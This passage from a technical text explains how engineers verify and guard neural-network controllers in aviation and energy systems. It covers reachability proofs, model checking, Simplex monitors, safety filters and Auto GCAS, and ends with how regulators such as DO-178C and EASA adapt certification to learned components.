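Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns one piece of advice at one moment, and none mentions a collision. A series of reasonable-looking turns could still bring two aircraft together. Sasaki (2026) draws the same distinction between the main verification competition, which tests networks on their own (open loop), and a companion event for networks that control a moving system (closed loop). Four tools entered the 2026 closed-loop event.

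Reachability analysis is the usual closed-loop method. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates every action the network could take from them, and uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this at each time step and checks that no set overlaps the unsafe region. Because the sets can be larger than necessary, the method may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, but any proof it does produce is still valid.

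In an invented example, a controller corrects an aircraft's deviation x from its path. Each step removes half of the deviation, and gusts add an error of up to 0.1. If x starts between −1 and 1, the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds these ranges calculates bounds on x of ±1.6 after one step, ±2.5 after two and ±3.85 after three, because it includes cases where the controller pushes the wrong way. A tool that accounts for the correction's dependence on x uses 0.5x ± 0.1 instead, and its bounds are ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3. Practical tools use shapes such as zonotopes, which can represent these dependencies across many variables.

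The second calculation also proves that a deviation that starts between −1 and 1 will always stay in that range, because every state in it leads to a state between −0.6 and 0.6. A set of states that the system can never leave once inside is called an invariant, and finding one avoids calculating thousands of steps.

Some designers train a second network to describe an invariant, and then verify that the invariant holds. The safety certificates in the competition work this way. The verifier receives a single network that combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics. It must show that the set described by the certificate contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves that set. The tasks have only two to six state variables because the proof has to cover the whole state space.

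ACAS Xu is difficult for reachability analysis because its advice changes abruptly. If a set of states straddles the boundary between advising a left turn and advising a right turn, the analysis has to follow both. The previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so the branches multiply every time the advice could change.

### Proofs with symbols instead of ranges

Collision avoidance is a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with sudden changes in advice. A theorem prover for hybrid systems works directly with the equations of motion, so one proof can cover every speed and altitude that meets the proof's conditions.

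Suppose two aircraft are level and one receives an advisory to descend at speed v. Its pilot responds after a delay d and accelerates downwards at a until reaching v. If the aircraft starts h feet below the intruder, the vertical gap t seconds after the advisory is

h + v(t − d) − v²/(2a)

once it has reached full speed. With the usual assumptions of a five-second delay and a quarter of g, and a descent of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), an aircraft that starts at the intruder's altitude is 100 feet below it after about 10.6 seconds. The gap then keeps growing. If the intruder stays level, the advisory therefore prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whenever the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds from horizontal conflict.

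In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to derive much more general conditions under which ACAS X's vertical advisories are safe. They compared these conditions with the advice in the version of ACAS X then under development and found states where the two conflicted. The conditions don't depend on how the advice was computed, so an engineer could also use them as the property to verify for a neural network.

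But a conflict between the conditions and the advice is not always a mistake. The ACAS X optimiser may accept a small risk to avoid an unnecessary alert, while a proof of this kind gives an unlikely gust the same weight as a common one.

### Calculating the probability of failure

Probabilistic model checking keeps the probabilities. Once a policy π determines the action in every state, a Markov decision process (MDP) becomes a Markov chain, and the probability P(s) of eventually failing from state s satisfies

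P(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) P(s′)

with P = 1 in failure states and P = 0 in states from which failure is impossible. This is the Bellman equation without rewards or a choice of action. A computer solves it numerically, with no random simulation.

For example, in the toy encounter used earlier to explain the ACAS X optimiser, the best policy waits once when two steps are left and the aircraft are at the same altitude. The altitude difference stays zero with probability 0.5, in which case the advisory that follows fails to separate the aircraft with probability 0.25. If the difference changes, an advisory removes the risk. The probability of a collision is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, compared with 37.5% without any advisory, so the risk ratio is one third.

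If nobody can put a probability on some choice, the analyst can leave the probability unspecified and calculate the worst case. If the pilot in the toy encounter may ignore the advisory, the worst case is 37.5%, the same as with no system. A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on how often pilots ignore advisories.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uses of model checking in satellites, pacemakers and railways, often to test whether a design meets a safety integrity level. In a study of an airbag system, analysts used it to compare two designs with the relevant standards and identify the causes of violations. Analysts have also checked Bluetooth protocol models with more than 10 billion states by exploiting the models' regular structure.

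This method works for a learned policy if the states are discrete. The analyst runs the network once for each state to fill in π, which is practical for the 10 million states of an ACAS X table. If variables are continuous, the analyst must first round them to a grid, and the answer then applies to the rounded model. Very small probabilities also require more computation, because a solver that stops when its answers change by less than one in a million cannot confirm a failure probability of one in a billion.

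### Limits for a learned power-flow model

Grid operators use AC optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the grid's limits. The exact calculation is slow for large grids, so researchers train neural networks to predict its solution. Prediction alone does not enforce the limits, so the predicted settings can be cheap but overload a line.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems for such networks from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inputs are the active and reactive power that customers draw, from 22 values in the smallest case to 402 in the largest. A second part of the network calculates how far the predicted solution violates four kinds of constraint:

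- the power entering and leaving each node must balance
- the flow on each line must stay within its limits
- each generator must stay within its range
- each voltage must stay within its range

The verifier has to show that, for every demand in a box around a known demand profile, no violation exceeds a tolerance. This is harder than checking an ordinary ReLU network because AC power flows involve sines, cosines and products of variables. In Ladner and colleagues' results, the winning tool settled 68 of 69 queries, and the fourth-best on this set settled 40.

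The 62 proofs guarantee limits on constraint violations, but they don't show that a plan is close to the cheapest or that the grid would survive the loss of a line, which an operator would also want to know. The input boxes vary the loads in ways that don't exactly match physical laws, and the designers chose the sizes and tolerances partly so that a simple search would not find a counterexample. To cover all the demand a grid might see, even the smallest case would need 10²² boxes if each spanned a tenth of the range of every input.

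Designers can guarantee some limits without a proof by clipping each generator's output to its permitted range. Clipping doesn't work for the power balance, because changing one generator's output affects flows everywhere else. An operator can also check the balance and the line limits for each plan before using it, which is much easier than finding the plan. A proof would then mainly show in advance that the controller's plans won't often fail that check.

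### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a learned controller is only useful if it proves the right property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slower intruder, and found that it could on 35 ACAS Xu networks. The researchers later changed their minds about the property and judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory and can do so even when the intruder is far away. A property that omits a hazard is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because a network can be proved to satisfy it without any warning of the hazard. The networks also covered only turn advice, which ACAS Xu can combine with vertical advice, as Katz and colleagues explain in their survey.

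Closed-loop proofs depend on a model of the physical system. In the competition's quadrotor problems, that model is a small neural network that approximates the equations of flight. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the learned controller only when it is flying this approximate quadrotor. Extending them to a real quadrotor would also require a bound on the error in the learned dynamics.

Sensors are harder still, because nobody has an equation for everything a camera might see. The taxiing problems replace the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every image the generator produces from given ranges of these inputs. The result does not extend to images the generator cannot produce, which may include a wet runway at sunset.

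Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer that add the same terms in a different order can therefore disagree, which matters if two advisories have almost equal scores. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of rounding. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle one tool could receive credit for proving a property and another for submitting a counterexample to it. Even under the new rules, a case very close to the limit can change from valid to invalid depending on the details of the computation.

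Verifiers contain bugs and rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but its developers acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote over two months under human direction, gave none and finished second.

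False proofs can also go undetected in the competition. On a set of 200 image-recognition queries, the tool ACT claimed a proof for every one, while the overall winner claimed 123. The designers of that set had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unpenalised. It is unclear from the scores whether ACT had a better method or a bug. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

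### Assumptions that somebody can check

The main reply to these objections is that simulations depend on the same assumptions about aircraft, sensors and pilots, usually without a complete list of them. Engineers have to write the assumptions down to prove anything, and can then deal with each one. They can allow for rounding by proving that the best advisory ranks ahead of the others by more than any possible rounding error. They can allow for errors in the dynamics by adding a disturbance to the model and comparing its size with flight data. A grid operator can check whether today's demand lies inside a verified box, and use the conventional optimiser if it does not.

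Some assumptions are easy to check, but only when it is too late to help. In the descent example, the proof assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds. If the response takes six, the aircraft is 25 feet short of the required 100 when it reaches the intruder, and a monitor that detects the delay at five seconds cannot recover the lost second. The engineer has to allow for this beforehand by proving the advisory safe for a delay of, say, eight seconds and raising an alarm at five. The system then has to alert three seconds earlier, which causes more nuisance alerts. The assumption that the intruder stays level is harder to check, because no measurement can confirm in advance what another pilot will do ten seconds later.

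## Monitors and backup controllers that guard a learned system in operation

Some assumptions fail only in operation, and fail too quickly for a person to react. Engineers therefore often pair a complex controller with an automatic guard that can overrule it, an approach called runtime assurance. The guard needs no access to the controller's inner workings, so it can protect against the mistakes of a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot.

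### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A primary controller is designed for performance and needs no proof of safety. A backup controller does much less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor watches the system, and a switch gives control to the backup if the primary controller is about to cause an accident.

This design targets faults like the one in the YFQ-42, an uncrewed combat aircraft prototype that crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

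The monitor is the hard part, because it has to do more than check whether the system is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The paper distinguishes states that break no rule from the smaller set of recoverable states, in which the backup can still keep the system within its limits from then on. The system has to switch to the backup before it leaves this smaller set.

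### When to pull up

Suppose an unmanned aircraft must stay above an altitude floor. It is descending at v feet per second, the backup takes t seconds to have any effect, and it then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

vt + v²/(2a)

feet. With a descent of 100 feet per second, a delay of one second and an acceleration of 32 feet per second squared (1 g), that is 100 + 156 = 256 feet. At 200 feet per second it is 825 feet, more than three times as much, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

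A monitor that switched at exactly 256 feet would still be too late if it checked only ten times a second. Just after a check, the primary controller might push the nose down and accelerate the descent at 1 g. By the next check, the aircraft would be 10 feet lower and descending at 103 feet per second, and it would need another 270 feet to recover. The monitor therefore has to switch at 280 feet. The switching height also needs further margins for errors in the altimeter and in the assumed strength of the pull-up.

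### Precomputed sets and simulated escapes

A single formula describes the recoverable states in this example. For a more complicated system, engineers can compute the set of recoverable states in advance with reachability methods, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller during operation. The monitor predicts where the primary controller's next action would lead and simulates the backup from that point. It allows the action only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the system can remain safe. A delivery robot could stand still, for example, while Hobbs and colleagues suggest holding circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

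If a new simulation finds no escape, the backup can still follow the last path that passed the check. An unverified planner, such as a neural network, can therefore propose escape paths, provided the check is sound. But longer simulated paths depend more on the accuracy of the model.

Precomputed sets have a different weakness. They are usually smaller than the true recoverable set, so the guard can take control from a primary controller that is doing nothing dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these unnecessary takeovers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They certify several backup controllers for different conditions in advance, then assemble the recoverable set that fits the current situation during operation.

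Their tests included a real wheeled robot whose primary controller had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. The guard's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Safety depends on the worst case, because a correct decision that arrives late may not save the robot. Even the slowest decision took less than a tenth of the time between control actions.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

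Simplex allows the primary controller to do anything until the last moment, then overrules it completely. A safety filter makes smaller corrections earlier. Its usual basis is a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive in the states the filter must keep the system in. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the action the primary controller proposed.

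For the altitude floor, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is h = z − v²/(2a), where z is the height above the floor. If u is the upward acceleration and α(h) = αh, the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

The table below applies this to an aircraft descending at 100 feet per second, with α = 0.5 per second. Each row is a separate situation, because a working filter would have slowed the aircraft before it got so low.

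| Height above floor (feet) | h (feet) | Least upward acceleration the filter allows (ft/s²) | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 244 | −7 | No limit |
| 300 | 144 | 9 | No limit |
| 200 | 44 | 25 | No limit |
| 156 | 0 | 32 | Full pull-up at 32 |

If the primary controller commands a continued descent at constant speed, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 400 feet and changes it to a gentle pull-up at 300 feet. A larger α delays the correction and makes it more abrupt. With α = 2, the filter would require a pull-up of only 4 feet per second squared at 200 feet.

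Hobbs and colleagues present smoothness as a main advantage of filters. But Jäger and colleagues list chattering, or rapid switching of the command, as a fault, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, since a command that varies smoothly with the true state may still change abruptly when the measured state is noisy. Simplex can also chatter if it returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger passes and that controller immediately recreates the danger. The common remedy is to keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition.

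A filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and sometimes there is no solution. The altitude condition never requires more than the available acceleration of 32 feet per second squared while h is positive. But if another aircraft is just above, a second condition may rule out climbing when the altitude condition requires it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, which brings back part of the Simplex design.

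Averaging the two controllers' commands can cause a collision. If the primary controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into it.

### Shielding a learning controller

A shield is the equivalent of a filter for systems with discrete states and actions, such as Markov decision processes (MDPs). It blocks every action that might leave the system unable to avoid a forbidden state.

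For example, a reservoir holds 10 units of water, and up to 2 units flow in at each step. A gate can release 2 units per step but takes one step to open. If the gate stays closed at level 7, the water could rise to 9 in the next step, which is still safe, but then to 11 while the gate opens. The shield therefore blocks "keep the gate closed" at any level above 6, and the learned policy chooses freely at 6 or below.

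Shields can also protect equipment during reinforcement learning (RL), when a policy tries actions partly at random. A penalty in the reward cannot guarantee that protection. But if a shield silently corrects bad actions during training, the policy gets no signal to avoid them and may come to depend on the shield in operation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the best way to include a guard in training is an open research question.

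A strict shield also needs realistic worst-case assumptions to be useful. If it had to account for any manoeuvre by a nearby aircraft, it would block most ordinary flight. Designers can instead block only actions whose probability of leading to a forbidden state exceeds a threshold, but then the shield needs an accurate model of those probabilities.

### Automatic recovery on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects against human error, has the longest public record of any guard in aviation. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

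In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had previously had six manual warning systems, which relied on a conscious pilot to respond.

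Warnings work better when someone is awake to respond. The US business aviation association (NBAA, 2026) credits terrain warning systems with cutting incidents of airliners flying into the ground while under control by 98% over two decades.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. A company executive gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the totals as 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such collisions.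 In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to fit the system to two types of jet, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

These counts come from organisations that developed the system, but individual saves are fairly convincing evidence because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without it. The counts don't show how often the guard fails when needed. Calculating that rate would also require a count of the crashes it should have prevented.

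The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

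This leaves little room for error, but false recoveries may be worse. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. As a rough calculation, if 600 aircraft each fly 250 hours a year, they log 1.8 million hours in 12 years, so 12 saves amount to one per 150,000 hours. Even one false recovery per 10,000 hours would mean 15 false recoveries for every save.

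### A standard for guards, and learned pilots in the air

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. It describes an architecture in which several recovery functions can overrule one complex controller, for instance to avoid terrain, other aircraft or no-fly zones. Most of the verification effort goes into the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. The original version followed the Simplex architecture, and a 2021 revision also allowed filters.

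When an aircraft has several recovery functions, two may need to act at once. One approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, which may mean entering a no-fly zone to avoid a hill. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the hill and the zone, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

In December 2022, machine-learning agents began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023, one flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Automatic limits could disconnect the agent, and safety pilots on board could take over, although DARPA said the pilots did not need to during the dogfights. Because safety pilots were there as well, the flights are weak evidence about how well automatic limits would work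 alone.

### Checking what a camera network reports

A safeguard against bad actions is of little use if it has the wrong position for the aircraft. When a neural network estimates that position, the system must also monitor the network's inputs and outputs.

The simplest monitors check whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions for which engineers designed and approved the system. Software can easily check altitude, distance to the runway or time of day. Detecting an unfamiliar image is harder. One method measures how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images, but it may miss a strange scene that the network represents much like a familiar one.

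*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses geometry to check a neural network's output. The network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. A second program calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. The monitor rejects the image if these expected corners are too far from the ones the network found, relative to the standard deviations. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), to detect a faulty satellite signal.

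Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on about 10,000 images and tested them on 1,261 others. The networks' average errors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 for versions with a conventional output layer. The new versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When the researchers simulated this error across the test images, the monitor's results were clearly separate from those for normal predictions.

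Four corners supply eight coordinates, and finding the aircraft's position and orientation uses six, which leaves the monitor only two for detecting errors. If the errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the chance that the sum of squared scaled errors exceeds a threshold c is then e^(−c/2). A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000, or three to four during a two-minute approach at 30 images a second. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 approaches, the threshold must rise to about 30, which lets larger errors through.

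The result is also sensitive to the network's uncertainty estimates, which were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, the lower threshold would reject about eight good images in 1,000 instead of one, and the higher threshold would cause a false alarm in about one approach in ten, a hundred times the intended rate.

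On unfamiliar images, the stated uncertainties may be badly wrong, and a conformal error band would not fix this because it also relies on new cases resembling old ones. The geometric check can still catch some of these errors, since the corners have to fit a real runway. But it cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. For example, if the network shifts all four corners left by the same amount, they look almost the same as they would from an aircraft pointing slightly further right. Detecting this kind of error requires another source of information, such as satellite navigation or an inertial sensor. Valentin and colleagues also call for tests on real-world images.

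### Reactor trips and grid relays

Energy systems used guards long before anyone proposed learned controllers for them. A reactor protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and in many designs the rods then fall into the core within a few seconds. The system needs no information about the cause or the ordinary controller's goal.

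Many plants use four measurement channels and trip the reactor when any two signal a trip, so a single false signal cannot shut down the plant. The trip fails only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel independently fails to respond once in 100 demands, this happens about 4 times in a million. As with backup pumps, this low rate depends on the channels failing independently. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all four, the trip fails about once in 10,000 demands, 25 times as often.

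A reactor trip leads to a safe state only if cooling continues, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts after one day. The operating reactors at Fukushima shut down correctly after the 2011 earthquake, but their fuel melted because the tsunami then disabled the cooling.

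Protective relays guard individual parts of a power grid. A distance relay divides the voltage on a line by the current to estimate how far away a short circuit is. If the ratio is low enough, the relay signals circuit breakers to disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. This protects the line but shifts its power onto other lines.

A heavily loaded line can have a ratio of voltage to current as low as that of a line with a distant short circuit. If normal voltage and current are both set to 1, a voltage of 0.85 and a current of 1.6 give a ratio of 0.53, which could trigger a relay with a threshold of 0.6. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major line under similar conditions, although the line had no fault. Other lines then tripped in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

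Relays are a poor guard against a learned controller that steers the whole grid into a weak state, because each relay can work correctly while the grid collapses. A grid has no equivalent of a reactor trip, since switching everything off is the accident that operators are trying to prevent, and restarting can take many hours. The last resort is to disconnect some customers automatically when the frequency falls, so that the remaining generators can supply the rest.

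A fixed-wing aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, so its backup has to be a working controller with good information. Circling in a holding pattern is safe only until the fuel runs out. For a grid-switching policy, the natural backup is to leave the switches as they are, but that helps only if the grid is not already overloaded.

### How guards fail

A fault that disables the primary controller may also disable the guard. In May 2023, an F-16 took off into cloud in South Korea and suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in less than 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation system and its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the instruments had shown a false horizon without a failure warning. The disoriented pilot descended too low to recover and ejected safely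 at 710 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS is supposed to stay inactive when a supporting system has failed. If it acted on a false horizon, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore included checks for missing signals and implausible values. In the 2023 crash, however, the pilot lost this protection in the kind of emergency it is meant for. Separate sensors and power supplies reduce this risk but add weight and cost.

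A backup can also encounter a situation it was not built for. The F-16's roll and pull-up requires enough speed, so Auto GCAS does not activate when the aircraft is too slow. It also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's combined system for preventing ground and mid-air collisions still needed a suitable data link between aircraft.

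Sometimes no safe action is left. When no heading keeps the required distance from the intruder, the trusted avoidance rule that Sunberg and colleagues used for unmanned aircraft chooses among the headings that give the greatest distance. A guard without such a rule may stop working once the system has left the recoverable set, for instance after a gust stronger than the designers assumed.

### Can a guard lower the standard for the learned part?

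Supporters of runtime assurance argue that the learned controller no longer needs the most demanding evidence, because the guard prevents its mistakes from causing accidents. Developers could also retrain the controller without verifying the guard again. Regulators already give some credit for independent protection.

The arithmetic behind this argument is attractive. If an accident requires the primary controller to need rescuing and the guard to fail,

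accident rate = rate of rescues needed × probability that the guard fails when needed

The system then meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour if the controller needs rescuing once in 100,000 hours and the guard fails once in 10,000 attempts. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating these two figures separately would take about 300,000 hours without a rescue and 30,000 successful rescues, compared with 3 billion hours for testing the complete system. Engineers would have to stage most of the rescues because few would occur naturally. A guard is also conventional software with a short specification, so engineers can support it with evidence that it is free of faults.

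But the second factor has to be the guard's probability of failure in the situations where the controller needs help, which are not typical. Suppose the guard fails once in 10,000 attempts in normal weather but once in 100 when there is ice on the wings, and half of all rescues happen in icing. It would then fail about once in 200 attempts on average, and the accident rate would be 50 times the target. Tests that stage rescues only in good weather would not reveal this.

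The formula also leaves out accidents that the guard causes by taking over unnecessarily. Auto GCAS is off during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a crash. A learned landing system would need a guard that works during landing.

Hobbs and colleagues, who favour runtime assurance, state that it should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. The case for holding the primary controller to a lower standard is strongest when the guard has its own sensors, can recover from a large set of states and can easily reach a safe state, as with the weak auxiliary rod at the PUR-1 reactor. The case is much weaker for an aircraft close to the ground.

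Even then, the learned controller's behaviour matters. An optimised policy often gains performance by operating close to a limit, so the guard may have to intervene far more often with a retrained version than with the old one, or in different conditions. The proof that the guard works from every recoverable state would remain valid, but developers would have to measure again how often it intervenes.

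## What aviation regulators require

Aviation rules already allow a function to meet a lower standard if an independent safeguard protects it. This is part of development assurance, under which the evidence a developer must produce depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Engineers designed development assurance for software that people write line by line. Regulators in Europe and the United States are now adapting it to trained components, and have made more progress with networks that recognise things than with policies that choose actions.

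### From hazard to line of code

Engineers start with ARP4761A, a guide to safety assessment from the standards body SAE International. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or, often worse, gave wrong information without warning. The severity of the worst effect sets a development assurance level under ARP4754B, the guide to developing aircraft and their systems. For software, DO-178C lists the objectives developers must meet at each level.

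| Worst effect | Target probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

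Suppose a camera system reports an airliner's position during a landing in fog. If it reports the wrong position without warning, the aircraft could miss the runway, so the function starts at Level A. If a separate system based on satellite navigation would also have to be wrong for the accident to happen, ARP4754B allows the developer to build one system to Level A and the other to Level C, or both to Level B, provided they are independent. This option accounts for much of the regulatory appeal of runtime assurance, because developers could build a conventional guard to Level A and the learned component to Level C.

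Under DO-178C, the developer traces each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to code and tests, and traces the code back to the requirements. The developer must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. The developer bases the tests on the requirements, and structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "alert if the intruder is close and either closing or hidden", four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

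None of this work produces a failure rate. In the safety assessment, analysts use failure rates for hardware but only a level for software, and DO-178C includes an explicit warning that a level does not imply a failure rate. The documents are recommended practice rather than law, although regulators accept them as a way to comply and few developers try another. In June 2026, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) added recommendations on parts of ARP4754B that are hard to put into practice.

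### What a trained network does to the chain

The program that runs an ACAS Xu network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. A single encounter runs this loop for all 300 hidden units, of which some will almost certainly be active and others inactive. One test can therefore execute every statement and take the ReLU decision both ways, which is close to the full coverage that Level A requires. But the network's advice depends on about 13,000 weights, and that test doesn't check the advice in any other encounter.

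Tracing fails even earlier, because a developer can write the requirement "find the runway in the image" but cannot link it to particular weights. Almost every weight affects the result for almost every image. The developer also cannot break the requirement down into detailed rules about pixels. A developer who could do so would have little reason to train a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system.

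Structural coverage is also meant to expose code that no requirement calls for. In conventional software, such code sits in branches that requirement-based tests never reach, where a coverage tool can find it. A neural network's unwanted behaviour uses the same weights as its wanted behaviour, so coverage cannot reveal it.

### Why regulators could accept ACAS X

Nobody wrote the ACAS X table by hand, and its entries do not trace to individual requirements. The developers and regulators solved this problem by making the table itself the requirement. RTCA's performance standard, now DO-385A, prescribes the logic and the tables, and a technical standard order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes them the basis for approving equipment. A manufacturer has to show that its unit gives the advisory the standard specifies for the same inputs. This is ordinary DO-178C work, because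 the code that looks up and averages the costs is simple and its correct outputs are known.

The standard's developers and the FAA still had to establish that the advice was good. They relied mainly on simulation, supported by 279 scripted flight encounters and a nine-month evaluation in normal operations. The scripted flights served to check the simulator, because there were too few of them to measure the risk of a near mid-air collision. By the zero-failure bound, 279 encounters without one could show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100 encounters.

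TCAS also gave regulators a benchmark. They could check whether the new system was at least as good as TCAS on each measure, which is easier than determining whether it is safe enough in absolute terms. Regulators have no existing system to compare with a learned controller that performs a new function.

A reinforcement learning (RL) policy could share some of the properties that made ACAS X acceptable. Its developers can freeze the network, and running it takes only simple arithmetic. They could publish the weights as the requirement, so that a manufacturer would only have to implement them correctly. But somebody would have to judge the weights, which are harder to review than the ACAS X table. A reviewer can look up the value of each advisory in any state in the table and plot the results to find irregularities. The developers can also solve the same model again and get the same table.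 Retraining an RL policy with a different random seed usually gives a different policy, so retraining to correct one fault may change the advice in unrelated situations.

The logic of a company's own learned flight controller is also less likely to be public than that of ACAS X. Aircraft from different manufacturers have to coordinate their avoidance manoeuvres, which is a strong reason for a common standard, and the FAA sponsored much of the work on ACAS X. A company that trains its own flight controller has commercial reasons to keep it private and no need to coordinate with competitors. Outsiders could still test a compiled program, as Lee and colleagues did with prototypes of ACAS X, but they would depend on the company for access. ACAS X is therefore a good precedent for a decision rule that an optimiser produced, but a weaker one for a private network that nobody outside the company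 has examined.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA proposes replacing the broken links with learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes it as an adaptation of development assurance that runs alongside the ordinary development cycle and the safety assessment. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA produced *CoDANN II* (2021) with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed neural networks for visual landing guidance. Its version of learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W.

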